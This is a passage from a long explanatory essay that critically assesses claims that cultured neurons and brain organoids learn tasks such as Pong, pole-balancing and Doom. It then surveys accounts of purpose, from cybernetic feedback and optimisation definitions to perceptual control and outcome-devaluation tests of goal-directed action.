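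The interface turns these three readings into slow, medium and fast pulses and delivers them to the same group of electrodes, which was in the middle of the chip in the main tests. The decoder counts spikes in three other regions, one for each action, and picks the region most active compared with its usual level. To do well, a culture therefore has to fire in different places in response to different pulse rates. Feedback resembles that in Pong, with regular bursts after a rewarded step and random pulses after any other.

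The researchers varied six properties of the stimulation, including its strength and rate. They screened all 1,296 combinations in runs of 30 steps on sixteen cultures, then ran longer tests of 64 combinations of the better values on ten cultures. Altogether the cultures spent about 4,000 hours on the task. Twelve of the 64 combinations gave consistent improvement over the controls. That is a fairer estimate of how often a promising setting works than twelve out of 1,296 (under 1%), because the other 1,232 combinations were never given the longer test.

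In one version of the longer test, cultures played five 30-step episodes with two minutes of rest between them. In the top 1% by performance, the share of correct actions went from 39% in the first episode to 33%, 36%, 39% and finally 53%. Guessing would give 33%. Chips with fluid and no cells never got above about 10%, so the interface couldn't solve the task by itself. The interface also stayed the same throughout each trial, which rules out a decoder that gradually learned to play.

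Zhou and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings with the actions reassigned among the three regions. On average this removed the improvement, as expected if the cultures had learned which regions to use. But swapping only left and right preserved about two thirds of the improvement, so the cultures had mainly learned when to go forward.

A bigger problem is that these results come from runs sorted by performance. Suppose the cultures learned nothing and their responses merely drifted, some towards the correct actions and some away from them. The runs that drifted the right way would get high scores and the others low ones. After sorting, the top group would appear to improve over the five episodes and the bottom group to get worse.

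The share of correct actions rose by about 3 percentage points per episode in the top 1% and fell by about 1 point in the bottom 1%. Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall as real adaptation that happened not to suit the task. Drift would explain both the rise and the fall, and the 2006 result is a reason to take that explanation seriously.

Some evidence suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation. The rise at the top is larger than the fall at the bottom, and the researchers report that good settings from one set of cultures also worked in others. A better test would be to fix the twelve settings in advance, run them on new cultures, and average every run. Undirected drift should roughly cancel out in that average, whereas learning should not. The test should also use longer rests between trials, because Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out that stimulation in one trial affected the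 next.

Given the same number of steps, the cultures also outscored a small reinforcement-learning network, by 18% in one version of the task and 25% in the other. The artificial network needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) found that cultures had a similar early advantage in Pong, and that connectivity within the cultures changed during play compared with rest. Cultures at rest receive no stimulation, so the stimulation itself could have caused that change, whether or not the cultures learned anything.

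These comparisons show how quickly a system improves, but not which part of it is improving. They can also make the cultures sound more capable than they are. A very short program could choose the correct action in the grid task every time by turning left if the smell is on the left, going forward if it is ahead, and turning right otherwise. The best cultures chose correctly about half the time.

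### An organoid with a coach

An organoid is a small piece of tissue grown from stem cells. Brain organoids are smaller than a peppercorn but can contain several million neurons. Robbins and colleagues used mouse organoids to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The cart has to keep moving left and right to stop the pole falling over, which is a standard test in engineering.

The researchers first mapped which neurons caused which others to fire. They then chose two neurons to receive pulses representing the pole's angle and two whose firing would push the cart. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than ten seconds in its first fifteen-minute cycle, they chose different neurons.

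An attempt ended when the pole tipped more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts were shorter on average than the last twenty, the organoid could receive a short burst of training pulses. These went to neurons other than the four that controlled the cart, and never arrived while the organoid was balancing the pole. In one condition there were no training pulses, in another they went to five randomly chosen neurons, and in the third a reinforcement-learning algorithm picked a pair of neurons based on which pairs had preceded improvement.

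A cycle counted as proficient if its better attempts passed a threshold of about 20 seconds, which the researchers set using the best 1% of results from a random controller. The December 2024 preprint gives these results (the counts follow from its percentages):

| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 (2.3%) |
| Random | 68 | 3 (4.4%) |
| Chosen by the algorithm, in alternation with other conditions | 92 | 21 (22.8%) |
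| Chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 64 (45.4%) |

The published version appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a rise from 4.5% with random training to 46% with adaptive training, and ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives nearly the same figures. But this compares random training in alternating cycles with adaptive training in every cycle. The like-for-like comparison in the preprint is 4.4% against 22.8%, which is still a large difference. The algorithm's choices may not account for all of the difference, because random pulses went to five neurons and chosen pulses went to two. The 432 cycles also came from only sixteen organoids.

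Drugs provide some evidence that the change was in the tissue. A figure description in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that two drugs, NBQX and APV, abolished learning. Together they block the receptors that most excitatory synapses rely on. The result rules out an artefact unrelated to synapses, but the drugs may also have stopped the neurons from passing signals to one another properly, in which case the tissue would have balanced the pole badly whether or not it could learn.

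The algorithm did nothing during an attempt, so whatever allowed an organoid to balance the pole for longer had to be in the organoid. But the algorithm recorded what had worked and used that record to select what to try next. When random choices replaced the algorithm's choices, most of the improvement disappeared.

The organoid responds to the pole from moment to moment, and its own synapses change after the pulses. But part of the search for a useful change happened in the software, which tracked performance and chose which neurons to stimulate. Ash Robbins, who led the work, makes a similar point when he compares the algorithm to "an artificial coach".

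After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its level before the coaching. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who wasn't involved, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". He meant this as praise, because he found it striking that such minimal tissue could improve at all. But his description seems at odds with the paper's title, which calls the learning "goal-directed".

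### When the decoder is trained

The digit experiment shows how much a trained decoder can do before the cells get any feedback. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used one culture of human neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They shrank each image to sixteen pixels and assigned each pixel an electrode. First they stimulated the culture with known digits and trained a decoder to recognise its responses. Then they froze the decoder and gave the culture feedback on each answer.

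The best method of encoding and decoding reached 91.9% accuracy before feedback and 95.6% with it. Learning by the cells can account for at most the 3.7-point difference, and these are the best results from 55 sessions with varying settings. A 0 and a 1 look quite different even at sixteen pixels, so a decoder could do well even if the culture merely passed on the pattern of stimulation. Schottlender and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a chip without cells, which would show how much of the accuracy depended on the culture.

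With each of the other four methods, accuracy fell once feedback began. With one, it dropped from 85.9% to 62.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps the culture's responses changed while the decoder stayed frozen, still fitted to the old ones. If so, the cells were changing, but not in a way that improved accuracy.

### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player moves through corridors and shoots monsters. Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that the culture had roughly 200,000 cells and played badly. TechRadar's *Can it play Doom?* repeats the company's explanation of how the setup works. The game's picture maps directly to patterns of stimulation, so when a monster appears on the left of the screen, the system stimulates the left of the culture's sensory area. Software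 then reads the resulting firing as commands to move or shoot.

This leaves out an important part of the system. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had paired the neurons with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, examined the code and found that the encoder, the algorithm and the reward loop all ran on conventional hardware. The decoder was trained too. Cole warned in his documentation that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of an artificial network that chooses actions. The decoder might then learn to play Doom itself. For example, it could survive longer by learning to keep moving or to hide in a corner, regardless of what the neurons did.

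Cole built in a way to replace the neural signal with random noise or silence and see whether the system still learns. Buntz (2026) reports trying this in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*. Over 451 episodes on one machine, the system passed a modest score threshold 27% of the time with the signal intact, 7% with noise and 8% with silence. It never killed a monster in any condition, so improvement meant surviving longer. Results varied a lot with the random starting point.

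Buntz concludes that the decoder wasn't simply ignoring its input, which seems right. But his test used only software, so even the "intact" signal didn't come from living cells. The test shows that Cole's software can get better at Doom when an informative signal takes the culture's place. Buntz acknowledges that only running the same checks on a live culture could show whether the neurons do the learning.

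The best evidence that the cells learn is a comparison in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, which reports that the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. This suggests the cells contributed something, but not necessarily by learning. A culture also adds randomness and transforms the input in complicated ways, and both can sometimes help a learning algorithm. Even a culture that never changed might help, as the tissue does in reservoir computing. The comparison would be more informative if the algorithm without neurons had received noise through the same channel.

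### Controls that separate the cells from the interface

No single control is enough, because each one rules out a different alternative.

- Freeze the encoder and decoder before measuring improvement. If the score still rises, neither of them can be responsible. Zhou and colleagues did this, as did Schottlender and colleagues after training their decoder.
- Replace the cells with noise, silence or plain fluid while the software goes on learning as usual. Any improvement that remains belongs to the software or the electronics. Passing this test still doesn't show that anything specifically neural is going on. Robbins and colleagues cite work in which an inanimate hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, improved at Pong when connected to the game. A material only needs some lasting response to past stimulation for this to be possible.
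- Give the culture feedback from another session. It then receives the same pulses, but they no longer depend on what it does. Bakkum, Chao and Potter's replay was a test of this kind, and it is the best evidence from the early experiments that learning depended on the culture's own behaviour.
- Block changes in synapses while leaving ordinary signalling as intact as possible. APV on its own would come closer to this than APV with NBQX, because the receptors it blocks matter more for strengthening many synapses than for everyday transmission.
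- Change which region stands for which action during live play. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the regions only in recordings, which can't show whether a culture would adapt to the new arrangement.
- Swap the parts after training. Connect the trained culture to a fresh interface, and the trained interface to a fresh culture, and see which pair keeps the skill. This needs to happen quickly, given how soon cultures forget. It may also be inconclusive if the two have adapted to each other and neither works well with a new partner.
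- Choose the settings on one group of cultures and test them on another, then report every run, including the bad ones. This guards against mistaking lucky drift for learning.

For Doom, the first two of these would provide much of the evidence needed. The researchers could run Cole's system with a live culture, and then with noise or silence in place of the culture's signals, while the decoder learned as before. They could then freeze the decoder and let the culture keep playing. If the score kept rising only when living cells were connected and feedback followed their performance, it would be reasonable to say that the neurons were learning to play.

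## Is steering towards a target enough?

Suppose such controls showed that a culture really had learned to bring the paddle to the ball. On the most permissive account of purpose, behaviour is purposeful if it heads for an end state and adjusts when disturbed. The culture wouldn't have to want the end state or have any idea of it. This account is more defensible than it sounds, but it counts some very simple objects as purposeful. It also doesn't settle what the cultures were steering towards, which may not have been the ball.

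### One end, many means

The American psychologist William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge to reach the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet, while Romeo changes his path to reach Juliet.

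James's other example involves less intelligence. Bubbles rising through a pail of water collect under an upturned jar and stay there. A frog that needs air also swims up into the jar, but it then searches until it finds its way back down and out under the rim. James treated pursuing a fixed end by varying the means as the sign of a mind. The permissive account relies on the same pattern but does not require a mind.

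### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known version of this account. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the account grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and a goal.

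The 1943 essay defines purpose by dividing behaviour into kinds. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as aimed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The essay makes this more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between a system's present state and the goal changes what the system does next in a way that narrows the gap.

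A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful by this definition. A clock isn't, although people make clocks for a purpose, because its movement isn't heading for any final condition. A snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful but without feedback. But they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback, on the grounds that some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. Presumably the snake's sight of the frog before the strike meets this requirement.

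The account is attractive partly because it removes an old worry about purposes, that a future event would have to cause a present one. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, explains how with the example of a toilet tank. After a flush the water falls, the float sinks and the valve opens. Water then flows in, the float rises and the valve closes. Each step causes the next in a loop, and the full tank, which comes last, causes none of them.

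The account also explains one kind of failure. A feedback system that corrects too strongly will overshoot, then overshoot in the other direction, with larger and larger swings. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that this happens in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. If a voluntary movement were only a sequence of muscle contractions that the brain triggered in advance, there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern.

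### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found the definitions far too loose. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. The word "correlation" also worried him, because it ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a tree has reached a definite relation to the tree, but nobody thinks the tree was its goal.

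Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A homing torpedo approaches a ship, but it also burns fuel, makes a noise and destroys itself. Perhaps we call the ship its goal only because its makers care about the ship. A fairly good answer is that the torpedo's feedback, and not only its makers' wishes, distinguishes the ship from the noise. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, but nothing in the torpedo adjusts to keep the noise at a certain level.

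In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener reply to a critic with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls were steering the car instead of a driver.

A car chasing a man might make the same next turn whether a driver or a machine was steering it, but different things could stop it. A driver might give up the chase on hearing that she had mistaken the man for someone else, while a machine that only steered towards him would carry on. Taylor held, in a rejoinder the same year, that purposes involve beliefs and desires, which may be unconscious. The example shows that steering can look the same with or without them, which supports Rosenblueth and Wiener if purpose is a pattern of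 behaviour, and Taylor if purpose is what explains the pattern.

### Plasticity, persistence and fields

Other writers tried to say exactly which patterns count. In 1950 the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff proposed directive correlation. When an anti-aircraft gun tracks an aircraft, for example, the aircraft's position a moment ago affects both where the aircraft is now and where the gun points. The aircraft's current position and the gun's aim are directively correlated, with a hit as the goal, if a different earlier position would have changed both and they would still have matched. A lucky shot from a gun bolted in place doesn't qualify, because it would have missed if the aircraft had been slightly further along. The boulder doesn't qualify either, because it would have missed the tree if it had started a few metres to the left.

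The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed similar ideas, usually called plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Persistence means compensating for disturbances on the way. Nagel also required that the thing that corrects and the thing that needs correcting can vary independently. He wanted to exclude objects like a pendulum, whose displacement determines its restoring force by physical law. A heater and a room meet this requirement, because a heater can run in a room that is already hot.

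The biologist Daniel McShea, later working with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, explains plasticity and persistence by a larger field that surrounds and guides the goal-directed thing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar can go off course in many ways, but the sugar has spread through the water, so the bacterium picks up new guidance wherever it ends up, unless it leaves the field. The Pong cultures fit this account in one respect, since all of their guidance came from stimulation that surrounded them.

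### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* presents nearly the same idea from computer science. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.001 the first step moves the guess from 1 to 1.004. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.9 while the program is running, the steps go the other way and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

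The two parts of Flint's definition closely match plasticity and persistence. Reaching the target from anywhere in the basin is plasticity, and recovering from disturbances is persistence. The two are almost a single requirement, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point.

CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness* makes the same connection. It describes a research project based on computer simulations of reaction networks. The networks withstood disturbances better when they had larger basins of attraction, which the project links to plasticity and persistence. The project counts a self-maintaining system as goal-directed only if the system can recover from disturbances. The circular currents in a liquid heated from below don't count, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them.

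Unlike Nagel and the others, Flint applies his definition to a whole physical system and refuses to ask which part does the optimising. This is his answer to Filan's puzzle about the liver that seems to optimise a bank balance. A person earning money and the economy around her together form an optimising system. Asking whether her liver is the optimiser is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The bottle cap isn't part of an optimising system, because if a drop of water gets out, nothing brings it back.

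In the Pong experiment, the system that might meet Flint's definition is the culture, the chip and the interface together. Meeting the definition wouldn't show whether the goal belongs to the cells.

### A marble, a thermostat and a bacterium

These accounts agree about Romeo and the torpedo. Simpler systems divide them:

| Account | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat with heater | Bacterium in a gradient |
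|---|---|---|---|
| James: one end, varying means | No | No | To some extent |
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: active, with negative feedback | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nagel: plasticity, persistence, independent variables | No | Yes | Yes |
| *The ground of optimization*: small target set, larger basin | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes |

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side, and returns if someone nudges it. Rosenblueth and colleagues can deny that it has a purpose because it supplies none of the energy, but this is a poor reason. They also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy comes from the air. By that standard, a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose, while a crow flapping to the same carcass would. Nagel's requirement of independence is a better reason for excluding the marble, because gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force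 at every point.

Flint counts a ball rolling into a valley, which is much like the marble, as a weak case of optimisation. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. He treats the difference as one of degree, in how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome. On this view, Romeo getting around the wall and the iron filings stopped by the card also differ only in degree.

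The thermostat can make up for an open window by running the heating for longer, but if furniture blocks the radiator, it has no other way to warm the room.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can't steer directly towards food. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It also compares the concentration of a chemical with what it was a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the bacterium drifts towards higher concentrations. At a barrier, its random turns may eventually take it round the edge, a little like the frog in the jar, although the bacterium has no separate method for dealing with obstacles.

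A culture that had learned Pong could be much like the thermostat. If it always responded to the pulses for "ball above" with firing that moved the paddle up, that would be negative feedback, and a fixed reflex would be enough to produce it. The permissive account therefore sets a low standard, which a culture could meet even if it had acquired only a habit.

### Can anything count as a target?

*Defining optimization* points out that whatever a system did, one could argue that it was optimising for exactly that outcome. To avoid this problem, we can look at what would have happened under different conditions. If someone moves one billiard ball while the balls are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement from the one they would otherwise have reached, so that original arrangement was not a target. Similarly, a satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there and does not tend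 to return to the old one.

Death is harder to exclude. Animals reach it from every starting point and despite many disturbances, but they don't aim at it. Flint considers a similar case, the tendency of the universe towards disorder, and replies that nearly all possible states are disordered, so disorder isn't a *small* target. The same reply works for death, because far more arrangements of an animal's atoms are dead than alive. But this depends on how one counts states. If one records only "alive" or "dead", there are two states, and death is one of them. A definition that relies on a small target needs a reason for counting states one way rather than another.

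*Defining optimization* suggests that simple attractors, as in the marble example, are just boring cases of optimisation. This seems right for optimisation, which need not be impressive, but is less convincing for purpose. Few people who accept that a marble is part of a weak optimising system would conclude that the marble has a weak purpose.

### Goals that aren't there

People also pursue things that aren't there. Someone may search her whole house for keys that she left at work. Her search has a purpose, but there are no keys in the house to send back signals, and she can't reach a final condition in which she finds them there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal object as an objection to feedback accounts in 1959.

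The usual reply is to locate the goal inside the system. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. On a very steep hill the car may never reach 65, but the setting still makes the engine work harder. Likewise, the searcher has some representation of her keys, whether or not they are in the house.

The reply works, but it gives up part of the account's appeal. The 1943 essay set out to classify behaviour by a system's inputs and outputs, leaving its internal organisation aside. If the goal is an internal setting, one has to find out whether the system has such a setting and what it is a setting of. One can read the dial on a thermostat, but nobody has identified anything comparable in a culture of neurons.

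It also changes what many goals are. Bacteria swim up gradients of some chemicals that they can't use as food. If their goal is food, it is missing in these cases, but nothing is missing if their goal is a higher reading from their chemical receptors. A culture receives only pulses, not a ball, so its target may likewise be something about the pulses.

### Finding the controlled quantity

Powers's central claim in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) is that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. A driver in a gusty wind keeps turning the wheel, while the car's position in the lane hardly changes. An observer who recorded only the wheel's movements would mostly learn about the wind. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, likewise describes organisms as collections of feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

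Powers calls the value at which a system keeps its input the "reference signal", and writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". An observer can discover what a system controls by looking for something that stays steadier than expected. In one of his experiments, a person watched four bars drift up and down at random on a screen, with a single handle that moved all four. The person chose one bar and used the handle to hold it still, which made the others no steadier.

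Here is a simplified version with two bars. Each bar's position is the handle's position plus that bar's drift.

| Moment | Handle | Drift of A | Position of A | Drift of B | Position of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| 3 | −3 | +4 | +1 | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | +4 | −5 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. It is 7.6 for the handle and 10.8 for the drift of A. If the two were unrelated, their variances would add up, and the position of A would have a variance of 18.4. In fact it is 0.4. For B, the expected variance is 7.6 + 8.4 = 16, and the actual variance is also 16. Powers combines the two figures in a stability factor,

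S = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance),

which is about −5.8 for A and 0 for B. The person is controlling A. In his own experiments, controlled bars typically scored between −4 and −9, while uncontrolled ones came close to 0 over ten minutes.

One more step is to cover A with a strip of cardboard. If the person controls A by watching it, this should end the control, and Powers found that it did. This step rules out the marble, which stays near the bottom of its bowl without sensing anything that one could cover up.

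The test can only assess quantities that somebody has thought of. Powers also asked people to control a more abstract feature of the display, such as the gap between two bars. Both bars then wandered about together, so an observer who tested each bar separately would have concluded that the person was controlling neither.

### Ball or pulses?

In Pong, the obvious candidate is the distance between paddle and ball. To test it, researchers could add a slow random drift to the paddle late in a session and see whether the culture's firing cancelled the drift. They would then stop the pulses that signal the ball's position, the equivalent of the cardboard strip.

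A culture is unlikely to score anywhere near −5.8. One that cancelled a fifth of the drift and made no other movements would score about −0.3. Over short runs, Powers found scores between −1 and +1 for bars that nobody was controlling, so it would take a lot of testing to tell weak control from none.

The existing results give some reason to doubt that cultures control distance for its own sake. If they naturally kept the distance small, they should have done so even in the no-feedback condition, where the pulses still indicated the ball's position. Yet they played worst in that condition. Cultures might still learn, through the pulses after hits and misses, to control distance the way a thermostat controls temperature.

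The other candidate, drawn from active inference, is the unpredictability of the input. Powers's analysis of a rat pressing a lever shows why the test is harder to apply here. Suppose the rat keeps its food at two pellets a minute and needs ten presses for each pellet, so it presses 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the predicted rate falls to 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets it falls to zero.

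A similar test could give a culture predictable stimulation regardless of how it plays and see whether its play gets worse. But the prediction for the rat depends on the rat stopping at a fixed amount of food. A system that minimises surprise has no such stopping point, and might go on playing just as hard. Powers also says his analysis doesn't deal with learning, which is the main thing the cultures were doing.

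### Reversing the feedback

In the original game, bringing the paddle to the ball also keeps the stimulation predictable, so it doesn't separate the two candidate targets. A more decisive experiment would swap the consequences, so that a hit brings random pulses and a miss brings a predictable burst.

If cultures are steering towards the ball, their rallies should still get longer. If they are steering towards predictable input, they should learn to miss and end up playing worse than cultures at rest. The second result would mean that hitting the ball was only a means to their target under the original rules. They would still be goal-directed in the permissive sense, since missing would be a new way of reaching the same target.

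The swap wouldn't show whether cultures learn by minimising surprise or because random pulses disrupt recently active connections. Cultures should learn to miss in either case, because random pulses would now follow hits. Telling the two explanations apart would still require a comparison with strong pulses in a fixed order.

Several details would need to change along with the rule. The two kinds of feedback should have equal strength and length, unlike those in the original game. The ball should also restart in the same way after hits and misses. Otherwise a miss would still send it off in a random direction, and hitting would remain more predictable in one way. A beginner already misses often and has little room to get worse, so researchers should record whether the paddle moves towards or away from the ball as well as counting hits.

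None of the three feedback conditions that Kagan and colleagues reported reversed the pairing, and Zhou and colleagues kept the original pairing in their grid task. In both experiments, a culture that was only making its input more predictable would have looked as though it was pursuing the goal the researchers had chosen.

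## Do the neurons act because of the outcome?

A culture that steered reliably towards predictable input could still be doing so out of habit, like a rat whose lever pressing no longer depends on the food. Animal psychologists distinguish habit from action aimed at an outcome by changing the outcome's value to the animal and seeing whether its behaviour changes at once. Kagan and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of feedback don't show which of the two the cultures were doing. A devaluation test of this kind might, but it would be hard to establish what a culture values and even harder to change it.

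### Tolman, Hull and the maze

In the 1930s the American psychologist Edward Tolman argued that learning is purposive. In his view, a rat in a maze learns what leads to what and uses this knowledge to get what it wants. His rival Clark Hull thought that bonds between stimuli and responses were enough to explain learning. In Hull's account, food strengthens the bond between the sight of a junction and the turn the rat made there, and the rat doesn't have to expect anything.

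An experiment in a plus-shaped maze seems to distinguish between these views. A rat starts in the south arm and finds food by turning right, into the east arm. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat that has learned a response turns right again and ends up in the west arm, while a rat that has learned a place turns left and goes east. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, psychologists traditionally regarded repeating the turn as a habit and returning to the food's location as purposeful.

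But a rat can know where the east arm is and run there out of habit rather than for the food. To test whether the food matters, an experimenter has to change something about the food.

### Belief and desire in a lever press

From the 1980s, Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, and colleagues including Christopher Adams, Cecilia Heyes and Bernard Balleine studied the old dispute through experiments. On their account, an action is goal-directed if it depends on both the knowledge that it causes the outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe these as a belief and a desire that together make the action rational.

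They wanted a standard that behaviour could fail. If nothing could count against explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, the explanation would apply equally well to a sunflower turning towards the light. They also point out that evolution makes an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings, whether or not the animal reasons. A useful test therefore has to create a situation where the usual behaviour no longer makes sense.

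Outcome devaluation creates one in three steps:

1. *Training.* A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. *Devaluation.* Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. A control rat gets the same pellets and the same injection on separate days and goes on liking them.
3. *Test.* Both rats return to the lever, but pressing now delivers nothing. Psychologists call this testing in extinction.

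Pressing the lever has never brought the first rat a pellet it disliked. If it presses less than the control rat from the beginning of the test, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also exposed them to another. Some rats were then made sick after eating the food they had worked for, and others after eating the other food. Sickness might make a rat sluggish or wary of eating in general, but that would affect both groups. Pressing fell more in the rats made sick after the food they had worked for, so the food had not merely strengthened the response.

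Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before one test they had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had been earning, and before another they had 45 minutes to drink a different one. They drank similar amounts, so they were about equally full both times. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavour they had been earning.

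### A stored score and a stored fact

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulation of this procedure in which food is worth 1 at first and −1 after devaluation. A smaller version with two systems shows why the test works. Each system presses a lever as long as it calculates that a press is worth more than the effort, which is set at 0.2.

System A stores one number, V, for the past worth of pressing. After each press it moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it received:

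V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V).

After 30 presses that each bring food, V is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96.

System B stores two numbers. One is the probability p that a press brings food, which it learns by the same rule and which also reaches 0.96. The other is the worth of food, w, which is 1. To decide whether to press, it multiplies them.

Now the food makes both systems ill while the lever is out of reach. System A has no separate record of the food, so V stays at 0.96. System B changes w to −1, and the worth of pressing immediately becomes −0.96. The table shows how many times each system then presses before it stops.

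| | Food still good, none delivered | Food devalued, none delivered | Food devalued and delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| System B | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Both systems eventually stop pressing when it brings no food, so stopping is not evidence of a goal. The evidence is the difference in pressing between the devalued and undevalued versions of the same system. The last column shows why the test has to withhold the food. If each press delivers food that is now bad, System A learns to stop after only five presses, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for System B.

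System B only stores two numbers and multiplies them, so passing the test doesn't require anything like human deliberation. Small nervous systems may do something similar. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* reports that crickets' learned responses to a signal are sensitive to devaluation at first, but not after extended training. The crickets had learned that one event signals another, which is less than learning that their own action causes an outcome. Still, the early sensitivity suggests that a system doesn't need a mammal's brain to store an expected outcome separately from a response.

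### Does practice turn actions into habits?

In the best-known result in this field, rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but after much more training they often press as much as control rats do, even though they would refuse the food if offered it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* calls this a seminal finding and lists repeated replications in animals and people, but the evidence as a whole is more mixed.

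In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) writes that about 360 pairings of response and food can produce a habit if the rat can press freely throughout long sessions. When his laboratory rewarded pressing only while a 30-second tone was on, devaluing the food still reduced the pressing after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pairings.

In that experiment, about half of the tones ended without a pellet. Bouton and his colleagues therefore compared rats that could earn at least one pellet in every tone with rats that could earn one in only half of them, keeping the total number of pairings equal. Only the rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit. Bouton attributes this to animals paying less attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable.

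Dickinson had proposed a different reason for the effect of overtraining. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences getting more reward when it presses more and less when it presses less. On this view, the loss of that experience matters more than the number of repetitions.

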